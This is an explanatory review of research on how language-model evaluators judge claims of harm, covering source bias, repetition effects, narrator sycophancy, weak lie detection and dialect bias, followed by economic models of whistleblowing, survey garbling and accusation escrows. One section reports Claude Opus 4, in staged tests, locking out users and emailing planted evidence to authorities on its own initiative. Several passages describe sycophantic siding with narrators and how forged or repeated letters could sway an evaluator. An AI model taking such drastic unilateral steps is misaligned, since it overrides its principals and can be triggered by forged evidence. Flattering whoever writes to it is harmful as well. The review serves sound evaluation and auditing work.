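An evaluator built on a language model may count a second copy of a letter as a second witness, because nothing in its training guarantees that it will treat the two differently. Researchers have measured how such models respond when sources conflict, when a story changes narrator and when some speakers are lying. They mostly used invented facts, quarrels from an internet forum and collections of known lies. None of these tests involved an AI evaluator reading testimony of harm, and newer models have replaced most of the models tested.

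### Institutions, individuals and repeated claims

Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 open-weight models (which anyone can download and run) 7,440 pairs of tables about invented people, buildings and organisations. The tables in each pair conflicted on one detail, such as a date of birth, and the model had to choose between them. The researchers recorded the probability of each answer when neither table had a source, then attributed the tables to different sources and measured how far the probability moved. They presented every pair in both orders so that a habit of picking the first table would not be mistaken for trust in a source.

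The models ranked government agencies above newspapers, and newspapers above named individuals and social media users. Eleven of the 13 models preferred both kinds of institution to both kinds of individual. They also favoured newspapers with larger circulations and social media accounts with more followers.

If a claimant writes that her appointment letter arrived a week late and the benefits agency insists that it arrived on time, a model with these preferences would lean toward the agency before considering whether the agency could know when the letter reached her. Some deference is reasonable for the facts that Schuster and her co-authors tested, since a civil registry is probably a better source for people's dates of birth than a stranger on social media. Deference is less reasonable when the institution is the accused party. They tested no such cases, so their results give a reason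 to check whether an evaluator under-credits a lone witness, but don't show that it does.

Repetition reversed the ranking. The researchers put one government table against a claim from social media users, and varied separately how many users made the claim and how many times the text appeared:

| How the social media claim appeared | Users | Copies of the text | Average shift from a single claim |
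|---|---|---|---|
| Two users, each with their own table | 2 | 2 | 33.9 points |
| Two users named above one shared table | 2 | 1 | 6.2 points |
| One user, with the same table twice | 1 | 2 | 30.0 points |

In the first and third arrangements, every model ended up favouring the social media version. In the second, they all still preferred the government source, even though two users contradicted it. Repeating the text had a strong effect on the models' preferences, while adding a second person had almost none. This is nearly the opposite of how evidence should be weighed, since only the second person could be an independent witness.

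An organiser could exploit this by sending the same claim many times. The agency could too, if its denial appeared in a press release, a letter to the inquiry and three newspaper stories. But the test repeated whole tables exactly, so it doesn't show whether 400 differently worded letters would have the same effect.

The researchers instructed the models to assess the credibility of the sources and warned them that "simple repetition of information should not influence your choice". This helped only somewhat, and in most cases the models still did not return to their original ranking.

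Training worked better. The researchers trained Gemma-3-4B, one of the smallest models, to give the same answers with a repeated table as the original model gave without one. They trained it on conflicts between newspapers and individuals, then tested it on conflicts between governments and social media users, adding a prompt about credibility. In the test, repetition moved the model's preference by 7.2 points, down from 33.2. When a government's table conflicted with one that had no source, the effect of repetition fell by 79.2%, and the model kept 72.5% of its original preference for the government.

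However, the training target was the original model's preferences. If that model gave institutions too much credit, the trained version would keep doing so, more consistently. Schuster and colleagues tried the method on one small model and say they do not know whether it would work on more realistic conflicts.

They also let the models decline to choose by adding the option "Can't be answered". That was the right answer, since the facts were invented and the tables equally plausible. Yet when no sources were given, seven of the 13 models assigned it less than 3% probability on average, and only one averaged above 50%. An evaluator that did the same would rule on disputes it had no means of settling. But the whole experiment required immediate answers, and models that reason at length before answering might abstain more.

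### The same quarrel in different words

Letters about a stopped payment tell a story, and how a story is told can change its effect even when the facts stay the same. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) measures this using 2,939 posts from "Am I the Asshole?", a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask strangers who was at fault. Gemini 2.5 Flash edited each post in 11 ways. Two reviewers checked 100 of the edited posts and judged that all of them preserved the core conflict. Four other models then gave 129,156 verdicts.

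Surface edits, such as removing a sentence or changing the weather, flipped 7.5% of verdicts. Those flips are probably noise, because the models' verdicts also changed on 4 to 13% of posts when the researchers resubmitted them unchanged. Retelling the story from another viewpoint flipped 24.3% of verdicts. The effect was largest in the third person, at 27.3%, but even a first-person version without the forum's usual language flipped 21.3%.

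Viewpoint may not explain all of this, because the retold versions also dropped the forum's jargon and the researchers adapted the question to suit the new format. But an evaluator faces much the same practical problem, since a caseworker who summarises a letter changes several things at once.

Retelling moved verdicts away from blaming one party and toward blaming everyone or no one. If the same happened with complaints about a benefits rule, an agency could soften the verdict on itself without changing any facts, by giving the evaluator third-person summaries instead of the letters. The effect might be small in clear cases, because across all the edits only 8.9% of verdicts that blamed the other party flipped, compared with 54% of those that blamed nobody.

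Other edits added a single persuasive remark and flipped 10.8% of verdicts. When the narrator added that most people thought they had overreacted, the share of verdicts blaming the narrator rose by 4.3 percentage points. This could be a sensible response, because other people's reactions are some evidence about what happened. Saying that the other party had "done this kind of thing before" was most effective at shifting blame onto that party. This remark would also be relevant if true, but the models had no way to check it.

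Models often judged narrators more harshly when they defended themselves. In one post, a man had questioned his girlfriend's decision to drink caffeinated tea, which often gave her severe anxiety. Three of the four models blamed nobody. The researchers then replaced his closing question, about whether he was in the wrong, with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", and three of the four models blamed him. Over the whole set, this kind of remark raised the share of verdicts against the narrator by 1.9 percentage points. The average effect is small, but it could hurt a claimant who had done nothing wrong and naturally said so, while a coached claimant would know to leave the sentence out.

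How the researchers asked for a verdict mattered about as much as who told the story. When they asked for an explanation before the verdict instead of after it, 22.8% of verdicts on unedited posts changed. Moving the same instructions into the system prompt, where an operator sets a model's standing instructions, changed 22.5%. When they gave the models only the post, without asking for a judgement, the share of replies blaming the narrator dropped from 38.2% to 9.2%, partly because many replies offered advice but no verdict.

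Whoever writes the evaluator's instructions can therefore influence its verdicts without sending any letters. Longer reasoning may not prevent this. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also tested four models that reason at length before answering, and changing how they were asked still flipped 19.4% of their verdicts. The four main models (GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B) all have successors, and the exact rates may well have changed.

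### Siding with whoever tells the story

A narrator may lose a little sympathy by insisting on his innocence, but he gains a considerable advantage by being the one who tells the story. Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ELEPHANT*, took 1,591 posts from the same forum whose narrators the community had cleared. They had GPT-4o rewrite each post from the point of view of the person in the wrong. Then they gave the two versions separately to 11 models and asked whether the narrator was at fault.

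A model with any consistent moral view should clear at most one narrator. On average, the models cleared both in 48% of cases. The rate ranged from 15% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash to 68% for Llama-3-8B. GPT-5, the newest model in the group, cleared both in 22%.

Rewriting the posts exaggerates the problem. *Measuring Moral Sycophancy Is Harder Than It Looks* (Wang, 2026), a five-week student project, found that 52% of the rewritten posts had lost important details. If a rewrite leaves out the worst thing the wrongdoer did, a model can reasonably clear that version as well as the original. When Wang kept only the faithful rewrites, the measured rate fell by 13 percentage points, but the effect was still substantial.

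Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, repeated the test on newer models with 1,000 of the pairs. They tested each model through the ordinary chat website and through its application programming interface (API), which software developers use to send text directly to a model. The table shows how often the model cleared both narrators.

| Model | API | Chat website |
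|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11.1% | 20.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.1% | 38.3% |
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 20.4% | 44.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 82.3% | 43.0% |

So the tendency persists in models from 2026, and a test of one version of a product is weak evidence about another version with the same name. The website was more accommodating for three of the models and much less accommodating for DeepSeek. Companies often add instructions to their chat websites that make the models warmer, but the experiment couldn't show whether this caused the difference. These figures probably share the fault that Wang found, because Klem and Peters used the same rewritten posts. They are also already becoming outdated, because OpenAI replaced GPT-5.3 as ChatGPT's default model while the researchers were still collecting answers.

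An institution that built an evaluator would probably use an API, so the first column is more relevant. But in all these tests the narrator was also the user asking for a judgement. In a consultation, the claimants write the letters and someone else asks for the judgement. If the benefits agency runs the evaluator and writes the prompt, a model that tries to please its user might side with the agency, but none of these studies tested that arrangement.

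An evaluator that hears only from claimants could also be wrong simply because it sees only their version of events. Retelling each letter in the third person does not fix the problem. When Cheng and colleagues tried this, the share of cases in which GPT-4o cleared both sides fell only from 40% to 35%, and for a large Llama model it rose from 67% to 68%. A more useful precaution is to run their test on the evaluator. Its operators could submit the claimant's account of a stopped payment, then the agency's account of the same payment, and see whether it sides with the writer both times. If it does, its verdict on either account alone is little evidence of who is right.

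### Telling true accounts from false ones

Evidence so far suggests that language models struggle to tell from a letter whether its writer is lying. Markowitz and Levine (2026), in *Theory-Guided Deception Detection*, tested four models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, on 700 statements that researchers already knew to be true or false. The statements came from trial defendants, hotel reviewers, people describing their friends and people denying that they had cheated. The models made 39,200 judgements. In half of them, a model could first look up passages from the main academic works on one of seven theories of deception. The models were right 54.5% of the time with this help and 54.6% without it.

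People do about as badly. *Generative AI Are More Truth-Biased Than Humans* (Markowitz and Hancock, 2024) puts human accuracy at 50 to 53%, and guessing would give 50%.

A detector this weak does more harm than its accuracy figure suggests. Without the theories, the models called 59.7% of statements true. If half of the statements were lies, that figure and the accuracy together imply that the models called about 45% of the lies false, but also about 36% of the true statements. The likelihood ratio of a "false" label is then 0.45 / 0.36, or roughly 1.26. Suppose 40 of the 400 hardship letters are inventions, and the same rates apply:

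- false letters that the model flags: 40 × 0.45 ≈ 18
- true letters that the model flags: 360 × 0.36 ≈ 129
- share of flagged letters that are false: 18 / 147 ≈ 12%

The evaluator already had the correct rate of false letters, 10%. If it discarded the flagged letters, it would reject 129 honest claimants and still accept 22 of the 40 false letters.

The theories changed how often the models judged statements to be true, but didn't make those judgments much more accurate. The models classified only 32.2% of statements as true when given the verifiability approach, which holds that honest people offer details that others could check. They classified 88.1% as true when given truth-default theory, which holds that people are mostly honest and mostly believe each other. If those rates carried over to the 400 letters, the evaluator would accept about 129 under the first theory and 352 under the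 second. An operator could choose between these outcomes by changing which theory the evaluator is given, while appearing to make it more scientific.

Older models had a strong tendency to believe statements. In Markowitz and Hancock's study, AI systems judged between 67% and 99% of statements true, compared with 59% to 64% for human judges. But whether a model leans toward belief or disbelief depends on the material. *The (in)efficacy of AI personas in deception detection experiments* (Markowitz and Levine, 2025) reports 12 studies with Gemini 1.5 Flash. The model leaned toward belief when people described their friends and toward disbelief when it watched interrogations about cheating. Its best accuracy was 57.7%, and asking it to play an FBI agent instead of an undergraduate made no meaningful difference.

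In an official inquiry, a letter reporting harm can read more like an answer under interrogation than a chat about a friend. A model might then treat the letter as suspect because of the setting, even if the claimant's words were the same.

Models may also treat a plausible statement as a sincere one. *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?* (2025) tested several models on written arguments that their writers did or did not believe. The models tended to call the texts truthful either way, and the study suggests that they were relying on whether the claims sounded factually right. Asking smaller models to reason step by step made them label more texts deceptive, while larger models mostly kept calling them truthful. Plausibility is a poor guide to sincerity, because a competent forger will invent an ordinary eviction, and a real claimant may have lost her flat through an absurd chain of errors.

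Miah and colleagues (2025), whose work Markowitz and Levine review, had more encouraging results with statements from real trials, which are the closest of their materials to testimony of harm. They reached nearly 80% accuracy on these, but did only slightly better than chance on hotel reviews and opinions about friends. An evaluator would still need to show the same accuracy on the kind of letter it receives before anyone was denied a hearing because of its judgment. Even then, 80% would be far too low to use alone. If that accuracy applied equally to true and false letters, the evaluator would flag 32 of the 40 invented letters and 72 of the 360 true ones.

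### Do models favour text that a model wrote?

Many claimants now draft their letters with AI, while many others do not. If an evaluator finds machine-written prose more convincing, it will favour those who use AI for a reason unrelated to what happened to them.

Existing evidence suggests that language models might favor machine-written text. In *AI–AI Bias*, Laurito and colleagues (2025) asked language models to choose between pairs of products, research papers and films, where a human had described one item and a machine had described the other. The models chose the machine-described item more often than human judges did. Schuster and her co-authors cite a 2024 study by Tan and colleagues in which models given two conflicting passages tended to prefer information that a language model had generated.

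Researchers already design experiments to account for the related possibility that a model prefers text it wrote itself. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva used Gemini 2.5 Flash to edit the forum posts in their study, so they did not use it to judge them. An evaluator could likewise avoid a model that many claimants had used for drafting, but often would not know which model that was.

None of this work compares two letters about the same hardship, one by the claimant and one by a chatbot, so the size of any advantage is unknown. An operator could measure it by taking 100 letters with confirmed facts, having a model rewrite them without adding anything, and checking how far the evaluator's estimates move. A person should also check the rewrites for new details.

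The bias would also affect disputes between claimants and institutions. An agency can have every reply polished, while a claimant with an old phone and no credit may type only a few lines. Penalising AI-written text instead would be no fairer, because it would disadvantage people who can't write without help.

### Does it matter who the speaker seems to be?

Schuster and colleagues tested whether models favour some sources over others by giving individual sources in their tables of conflicting facts different ages, genders and academic titles. Most models slightly preferred women, older people and those with titles. The small size of these effects is mildly reassuring about such labels, but the facts at issue had nothing to do with the sources' own lives, so the experiment can't show whether a model would believe a young man as readily as an old woman when each says that a stopped payment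 left them hungry.

An audit also can't rely on asking a model which sources it trusts, because the answer may contradict the model's behaviour. When the researchers asked models directly which of two sources was more credible, their answers usually agreed with their behaviour and showed stronger preferences. But in 38 of 195 comparisons, a model that had significantly favoured one kind of source when sources conflicted said that it would rate the other kind higher.

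Dialect may influence language models more than any label does. Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *AI Generates Covertly Racist Decisions About People Based on Their Dialect*, gave models short texts in African American English and in Standard American English, without stating the speakers' race. The models matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs. In hypothetical trials where the text was the only evidence, they were also more likely to convict those speakers and to sentence them to death. When the researchers asked directly about Black people, some of the models gave fairly favourable descriptions.

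Those models are now old, and the tests concerned jobs and punishments, not whether a model believed a speaker's account of what had happened. But the tests show why removing names and demographic details from letters would not hide a claimant's group from an evaluator, since her grammar may reveal it as clearly as those details would.

More recent work suggests that models also agree more readily with some groups than with others. In their review of earlier research, Klem and Peters describe a 2026 study by Maltbie and Raval in which models agreed with false claims at different rates depending on the user's apparent demographic characteristics, and were especially agreeable toward Hispanic personas. Such a model might look generous to a group when it was failing to check that group's claims. An organiser who noticed this could write all of his invented letters as if they came from members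 of that group.

An evaluator's operators could test for both problems by submitting one confirmed account and one false account, each in several dialects and under several identities. If the evaluator is less likely to accept the confirmed account in one dialect, speakers of that dialect will need more evidence for their accounts to be accepted. If it is more likely to accept the false account in some dialect, a forger could write in that dialect to seem more credible. The average acceptance rate for each group could hide both errors, because one lowers the average and the other raises it.

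### Acting on staged evidence

So far the models have only answered questions. A model that can send emails or run commands may act on a claim of harm, and developers have staged scenarios to see whether this happens.

In May 2025, Anthropic published *System Card: Claude Opus 4 & Claude Sonnet 4*, the safety report that accompanied those two models. It reported that Claude Opus 4 often took drastic steps when testers put it in a scenario with serious wrongdoing by its users, gave it access to a command line and told it to act boldly or take initiative. The model sometimes locked users out of systems, or emailed its evidence to journalists and law enforcement. In one example, it worked for a fictional drug company, found records of falsified clinical trial results and wrote to the US drug regulator.

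The testers had invented the company, the records and the patients in that example, and the model acted on the false records. A person who wanted to harm a real company could plant similar records where the company's AI system would find them. The system card warns of a similar danger, that such interventions could misfire if users give the model incomplete or misleading information.

The testers designed the evidence to look overwhelming and encouraged initiative in a way that most operators would not, so the result does not show that any forged file would prompt an AI to act as a whistleblower. It also comes only from Claude Opus 4, which has had several successors, under particular instructions. The result still matters for an AI evaluator, because an organisation that wants to protect victims might well tell its system to take initiative.

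Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, sets out how the company wants its models to think and behave. It warns that someone may deceive Claude to trigger a harmful intervention, and that this can be hard to detect from inside a single conversation. Its other reasons for caution are that Claude often lacks the wider context, cannot always check claims independently or take time to consult colleagues, and may repeat the same mistake across many conversations.

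For these reasons, the constitution favours milder responses, such as raising a concern or declining to continue, over drastic action on Claude's own initiative. It accepts that reporting severe misconduct to outsiders without authorisation could be justified in principle, after other options have failed. But it says Claude should rule this out for now, because Anthropic doesn't think Claude's judgement is good enough yet and mistakes could do serious harm.

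This is a statement of what a company wants, so it is not evidence of how its models behave. The policy may also fail a claimant whose report is true and urgent, if the model only raises a concern with the agency that stopped her payment. Restraint is most justified when an action is hard to undo and a person could check the evidence first. An evaluator that can phone a landlord, or ask a caseworker to do so, has less reason to choose between believing a letter completely and doing nothing.

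Limiting an evaluator to written verdicts would not by itself remove the danger. If the benefits agency had agreed to suspend any rule that received a negative verdict, a batch of forged letters could change thousands of people's payments without the model taking any other action.

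## How the evaluator's rule changes who speaks

If a negative verdict forces the benefits agency to suspend a rule, everyone involved has a reason to adapt to how the evaluator reaches its verdicts. Forgers learn what to fabricate, the agency learns whom to intimidate, and claimants weigh whether speaking up is worth the risk. The reports the evaluator receives therefore depend partly on how it uses them. An evaluation method that extracts the most information from today's letters may stop people from writing honestly next year.

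### A threat that costs nothing

Chassang and Padró i Miquel (2014), in *Corruption, Intimidation, and Whistle-blowing*, model an official who may be corrupt, a witness who sees whether he is, and an authority that can intervene. Events run in this order:

1. The authority commits to how often it will intervene after each of two messages, "corrupt" and "not corrupt".
2. The official commits to how he will punish the witness if the authority intervenes, and decides whether to be corrupt.
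3. The witness sees what he did and sends a message.
4. The authority intervenes or doesn't, and the official carries out whatever punishment he threatened.

The official never sees the message. He sees only whether an intervention happens, and has to infer from that whether the witness spoke.

Suppose the manager of a benefits office posts appointment letters late, so that more claimants miss their appointments and he meets a savings target. Only one clerk knows. The evaluator sends an inspector whenever she complains, and only then, so an inspector's arrival proves that she complained. The manager warns her that he will sack her if an inspector turns up. She keeps quiet, no inspector comes, and he never has to carry out the threat.

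Now suppose the inspector comes 75% of the time after a complaint and 25% of the time without one. Say that posting the letters late earns the manager a £10,000 bonus, an inspection costs him £25,000 if he is guilty and nothing if he is honest, and sacking the clerk would cost him £20,000 in legal bills and recruitment. The threat is still frightening enough to silence her. His options are:

- post the letters on time: £0
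- post them late without a threat, so that she complains: £10,000 − 0.75 × £25,000 = −£8,750
- post them late and threaten her: £10,000 − 0.25 × £25,000 − 0.25 × £20,000 = −£1,250

He does best to behave. The threat has become expensive because inspectors sometimes come even when the clerk stays silent, and he has committed himself to sacking her when they do. Random inspections alone would not have deterred him. If inspectors came 25% of the time whatever the clerk said, he would have no need to threaten her, and posting the letters late would earn him £3,750 on average.

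Chassang and Padró i Miquel measure how much an intervention reveals by the ratio of the two intervention rates. Here the ratio is 3, which is also the likelihood ratio the manager should use. If he had thought the clerk equally likely to have spoken or kept quiet, an inspection would make him 75% sure that the clerk had spoken. Under the first rule, it would have made him certain.

The drawback of this protection is that the evaluator inspects some honest offices and ignores a quarter of the complaints it receives. Ignoring some complaints can be worthwhile, because an evaluator that followed up every complaint would have to inspect a third of the quiet offices to keep the ratio at 3.

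The evaluator must also avoid revealing the clerk's identity in other ways. If the notice of inspection quotes her letter, the manager will know who wrote it, however carefully the evaluator chose its rates. An AI evaluator could easily make this mistake if it explains each verdict by citing the testimony behind it.

### Why silence proves so little

When the threat works, the clerk stays silent whether or not the manager is guilty, so her silence has a likelihood ratio of 1. Chassang and Padró i Miquel give the example of eBay's feedback system, in which an early study found that 99.1% of ratings were positive. They think the threat of retaliation had made the ratings nearly uninformative.

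If complaints fall after an evaluator begins enforcing its verdicts, the evaluator can't tell from that alone whether behaviour has improved or people have become more afraid. Chassang and Padró i Miquel suggest first making it safe enough for people to complain, then increasing enforcement while keeping the same ratio between inspection rates for offices with and without complaints. For example, the evaluator might inspect 3% of offices with complaints and 1% of those without, then raise the rates to 75% and 25%. In their model, if the official's behaviour stays the same, what witnesses say depends only on this ratio. A fall in complaints would then point to better behaviour, and the evaluator could use such changes to estimate upper and lower bounds on how much corruption remains hidden.

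The method works only if the manager believes that inspectors can come without a complaint. It also protects liars, such as the malicious witnesses in Chassang and Padró i Miquel's general model, who benefit when the authority intervenes against an honest official. A clerk who wanted the manager's job could invent the late letters and then tell him the inspection must have been random.

### Adding up doubtful accusations

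When several people accuse the same person, the evaluator also has to decide whether to combine their accusations. *Crime Aggregation, Deterrence, and Witness Credibility* (Pei and Strulovici, 2021) begins with an example in which combining them looks like common sense. A defendant is charged with two offences. The judge thinks he committed each with probability 0.8, independently of the other, and the threshold for conviction is 0.9. A judge who considers each charge separately must acquit him of both, even though the probability that he committed at least one is 1 − 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.96. Another defendant, who faces a single charge and is guilty with probability 0.91, may be convicted.

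Some legal scholars therefore argue that courts should convict whenever the probability that the defendant committed at least one offence passes the threshold. Firms often do something similar when they dismiss an employee after several complaints.

The example treats each 0.8 as fixed, however. Pei and Strulovici ask what happens once the offender and the witnesses know how the judge will combine the accusations. Their main assumptions are:

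- One person has two opportunities to offend, each with its own witness, who sees only that opportunity.
- His gain from an offence is very small compared with the punishment if the judge convicts him.
- The witnesses decide at the same time whether to accuse him. Each would like a real offender to be convicted, but may also have a grudge or a loyalty unrelated to the offence.
- Accusing him has a personal cost, such as retaliation or stigma, which is higher if he is acquitted.
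- The judge has no evidence except the accusations.

If the judge pools the accusations, the argument goes as follows:

1. A single accusation can't be enough to convict. If it were, two would make conviction certain, and the punishment is so severe that he would never offend. But then every accusation would be false and the judge would have no reason to convict. In a stable outcome, he therefore risks conviction only when both witnesses accuse him.
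2. This makes a second offence riskier than the first. Suppose a witness accuses him with probability 0.3 if she saw an offence and 0.2 if she didn't. Both accuse him with probability 0.04 if he commits no offence, 0.06 if he commits one and 0.09 if he commits two. The first offence adds 0.02 to this risk and the second adds 0.03. If the first is only just worth it to him, he stops there.
3. A witness who saw an offence can therefore infer that the other witness did not see one. A witness who saw nothing thinks that the other may have.
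4. Each witness would rather not be the only accuser, because an accusation that fails costs her more. The real witness expects less support and is more likely to hold back. Someone with a grudge expects more support and is more likely to speak.
5. True and false accusations become almost equally common. As the gain from offending shrinks relative to the punishment, the likelihood ratio of an accusation approaches 1.

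Evidence this weak can raise the judge's belief in the person's guilt to 0.9 only if her belief was already close to 0.9 before she heard it. In Pei and Strulovici's equilibrium, the person offends with probability close to 0.9, because an offence barely increases his risk of conviction.

If the judge considers each accusation separately, two accusations make conviction exactly twice as likely as one. A second offence then adds the same risk as the first, so whether a potential offender commits one doesn't affect whether he commits the other. A witness who saw an offence has no reason to think she is the only one, and her accusation still has a likelihood ratio above 1. The size of that ratio depends on how many people have a motive to accuse falsely.

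Separate judgment doesn't always prevent more offences, because the offender now sometimes commits both. Suppose society accepts at most 10% of convictions being wrongful. Pei and Strulovici's formula implies that separate judgment leads to fewer offences only if the likelihood ratio of an accusation under that rule exceeds (0.9 / 0.1) / 2 + 1 = 5.5. If false accusers are common enough to push the ratio below 5.5, pooling leads to fewer offences, even though accusations under pooling are nearly worthless as evidence.

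These results describe behavior after everyone has learned the rule. Pei and Strulovici suggest that abusers before the #MeToo movement probably underestimated the consequences they might face. A man who never expected anyone to add up the accusations against him had no reason to stop at one victim. The model therefore gives little reason to distrust several accusations about his past conduct.

In an earlier version of the paper, Pei and Strulovici (2020) report that a milder punishment can make accusations more informative, and even improve deterrence, when the judge pools them. An evaluator that needs to combine weak reports may therefore get more information from them if its verdict leads to an investigation instead of the accused being fired.

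### Prompt and late accusations

A victim's beliefs about whether there are other victims depend on the kind of offender she faces. In Pei and Strulovici's model, the offender is calculating and avoids a second victim. Lee and Suen (2020), in *Credibility of Crime Allegations*, consider sexual offenders who tend to repeat their crimes. In their model, a true victim is more confident that there is another victim than a false accuser is that there is another false accuser.

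In this model, an accuser can speak immediately or wait to see whether anyone else does. True and false accusers face the same burdens in speaking and care equally about the outcome, so they differ only in what they expect of other accusers. People for whom speaking is a small burden do it immediately, while others wait and speak only if someone else has. Going first encourages others to come forward, which matters more to true victims because they are more likely to think there are others. True victims are therefore more likely to speak promptly, and a late accusation deserves somewhat less belief.

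Learning that an accusation was late may reduce its credibility only slightly. Suppose 60% of true accusers speak promptly and 40% of false ones do. A late accusation then has a likelihood ratio of 0.4 / 0.6, or about 0.67. This would lower an evaluator's probability that the accusation was true from 0.8 to about 0.73.

Accusers may also delay for innocent reasons that have little to do with waiting for others to come forward. Lee and Suen note that retaliation may hurt an accuser much less once she has left the firm. They also describe the case of Jerry Sandusky, an American football coach. The first person to report him, in 2008, was not believed, and the authorities said that they needed more victims before they could charge him. His arrest followed a second report, in 2010, which an evaluator that ignored late reports would have rejected because the incident was more than ten years old.

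### Hard garbling in a garment factory

In *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations*, Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues (2023) tested whether deniability encourages real people to speak. In a phone survey, they asked 2,245 workers at two plants of a large clothing manufacturer in Bangladesh whether their line supervisor had threatened, physically harassed or sexually harassed them in the past year.

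For some workers, chosen at random, the interviewers recorded the answers as given. For the others they used hard garbling, which automatically recorded one in five "no" answers as "yes" and left every "yes" unchanged. The interviewers explained this before asking about harassment. If a recorded "yes" leaked, the worker could say that she had answered "no" and the system had changed it.

| Type of harassment | Reported in the comparison group | Increase with hard garbling |
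|---|---|---|
| Threats | 9.9% | 45% |
| Physical harassment | 1.5% | 290% |
| Sexual harassment | 1.8% | 271% |

The comparison group answered direct questions, without extra conversation to build trust, and the survey recorded their teams and supervisors. The increases of 290% and 271% are large because so few of these workers reported physical or sexual harassment, but all three increases were between four and five percentage points.

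The researchers can recover the rate of intended complaints because they know how many answers the system changes. Take 1,000 workers, of whom 50 answer "yes" and 950 answer "no". The system changes a fifth of the "no" answers, or 190, so the records show 240 complaints. Someone who sees only the records can work backwards:

- share recorded as "yes": 240 / 1,000 = 0.24
- share who really answered "yes": (0.24 − 0.20) / (1 − 0.20) = 0.05

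The 5% estimate is correct. But only 50 of the 240 people with a recorded "yes" actually complained, so the chance that any one of them did is about 21%.

If the system decides separately for each person whether to change their answer, the number of changed answers varies by chance. In this example, that variation would give the estimate a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points, which is large compared with a true rate of 5%. The Bangladesh survey instead aimed to select exactly two of every ten workers in advance and record "yes" for them whatever they said. With 1,000 workers, this would cut the error from garbling to about 0.3 points, but it gives workers slightly less protection if the data leak.

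Older survey methods ask respondents to add the randomness themselves, for example by rolling a die and answering "yes" on a 1 or 2 whatever the truth. Frightened people often answer "no" anyway, and if enough of them do, a "yes" becomes incriminating again. Hard garbling doesn't depend on respondents following such instructions, but they have to trust whoever runs it. A claimant might reasonably doubt that the benefits agency's own computer would change anyone's answers, so it would be better for an independent body to run the survey.

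The workers may have responded to the garbling itself, or just to an interviewer telling them that it was safe to report. Boudreau and colleagues also asked everyone a sensitive question about supervisors obstructing requests for leave, and recorded those answers without garbling. Workers who had just answered the garbled questions were no more likely to say "yes" to this one. That suggests they understood which answers were protected, though the researchers say they can't settle the question. When Gonzalez-Torres, Boudreau and colleagues (2025) presented the work at a conference two years later, they repeated the main figures and still listed the paper as unpublished.

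### How isolated were the victims?

In teams where at least one worker reported a type of harassment under hard garbling, the researchers estimated that a second worker reported the same type 17% of the time for threats, 14% for physical harassment and 8% for sexual harassment. They conclude that a rule requiring several accusers would miss most cases.

These percentages exaggerate how isolated the victims were, because they come from about seven surveyed workers per team, while the average team had 53 members. Under hard garbling, 7.7% of workers reported sexual harassment. At that rate, about four people in a team of 53 would have reported it if asked.

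Even so, asking everyone directly might not have produced two accusers, because at the comparison group's rate of 1.8%, a team of 53 would produce about one report. Many teams would have had several victims but at most one complaint. A rule requiring two accusers would still miss many cases, mostly because people were afraid to speak and partly because some teams had no second victim.

### Why garbling does not stop fabrication

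Hard garbling protects a false "yes" just as well as a true one. The formula removes only the answers that the system changed, so lies stay in the estimate. If 20 of the 50 people who answered "yes" in the example were lying, the formula would still give 5%, although the true rate was 3%.

Boudreau and colleagues think that false reports were unlikely in their survey because reporting harassment carries such a stigma. They also tested for one likely motive, the hope of promotion. Factories usually promote only workers with at least eight years of schooling to supervisor, so these workers would gain most from falsely accusing a supervisor. If ambition explained the extra reports, hard garbling should have increased reporting more among these workers. The researchers found no consistent pattern of this.

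But a false report in this survey could have achieved almost nothing, since senior managers received only overall statistics. People would be more tempted to lie if a recorded "yes" could block a supervisor's promotion. VoxDev's *Providing plausible deniability empowers workers to report harassment* (2023), the researchers' article on the experiment, suggests sending the supervisor to a training seminar or giving him a more thorough annual review. These are reasonable responses to such uncertain evidence, and a rival would gain little from triggering them. Firing him would require further investigation.

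The survey was well protected against reports in bulk by its sampling, not by garbling. The researchers chose whom to call from the company's staff list, so nobody could add a thousand imaginary workers. An evaluator can't garble letters that people choose to send it, because people with nothing to report don't write, which leaves no "no" answers to change. To use garbling, it would have to draw a sample of affected people and ask them.

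### Escrows and the second accuser

Garbling conceals who complained. An accusation escrow instead holds a victim's accusation and passes it to the authorities only if enough other people name the same person. Lee and Suen describe one such system, Callisto, which required two accusations and which eight universities had adopted by 2017.

The advantage of an escrow is that no victim has to go first. A victim who would otherwise wait for someone else can deposit her account today, and if no other account matches it, the offender never learns of it. If the escrow keeps every account secret until there is a match, it can also provide good evidence that the accounts are independent.

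The main objection is that an escrow builds in a demand for corroboration. If an offender has only one victim, her accusation stays there forever. Suppose each victim deposits an accusation with probability 0.3, independently of the others:

| Number of victims | At least one deposits | At least two deposit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 0% |
| 2 | 51% | 9% |
| 3 | 66% | 22% |
| 10 | 97% | 85% |

The escrow works well against offenders with many victims but badly against those with few, though it might make up for this if it persuaded many more victims to come forward. For an offender with three victims, each victim's probability of depositing a report would have to roughly double, to 0.61, for the escrow to produce a match as often as an open system would receive at least one report.

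Lee and Suen argue that, outside an escrow, an accuser's willingness to go first is some evidence that they are telling the truth. An escrow removes this evidence because it takes away the reason to wait, for true and false accusers alike. In their model, two accusations made through Callisto are less credible than two made in the open. If the authorities set a high standard for acting, forcing every report through the escrow can make victims less willing to report.

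A calculating offender who knows the threshold is two reports also has a reason to stop at one victim, as in Pei and Strulovici's model. Two friends with a grudge can easily meet that threshold by depositing matching stories. If the escrow let people open accounts without checking their identity, one person could deposit both.

The escrow could reduce the damage by letting each depositor choose what happens if no match appears. She could ask it to release her report after six months, or when she leaves her job. A single report could then still reach an investigator.

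### From a defendant to a practice

Most of this research concerns an accused person, whereas an AI evaluator judges a practice, such as the missed-appointment rule. This difference affects Pei and Strulovici's argument most. A calculating offender can stop at one victim, but a benefits rule applies to thousands of people, so a claimant whose payment has stopped has good reason to think others have lost theirs too. The agency might still imitate the calculating offender by quietly waiving the rule for claimants who have lawyers. Complaints would then fall while the people least able to complain kept losing their payments.

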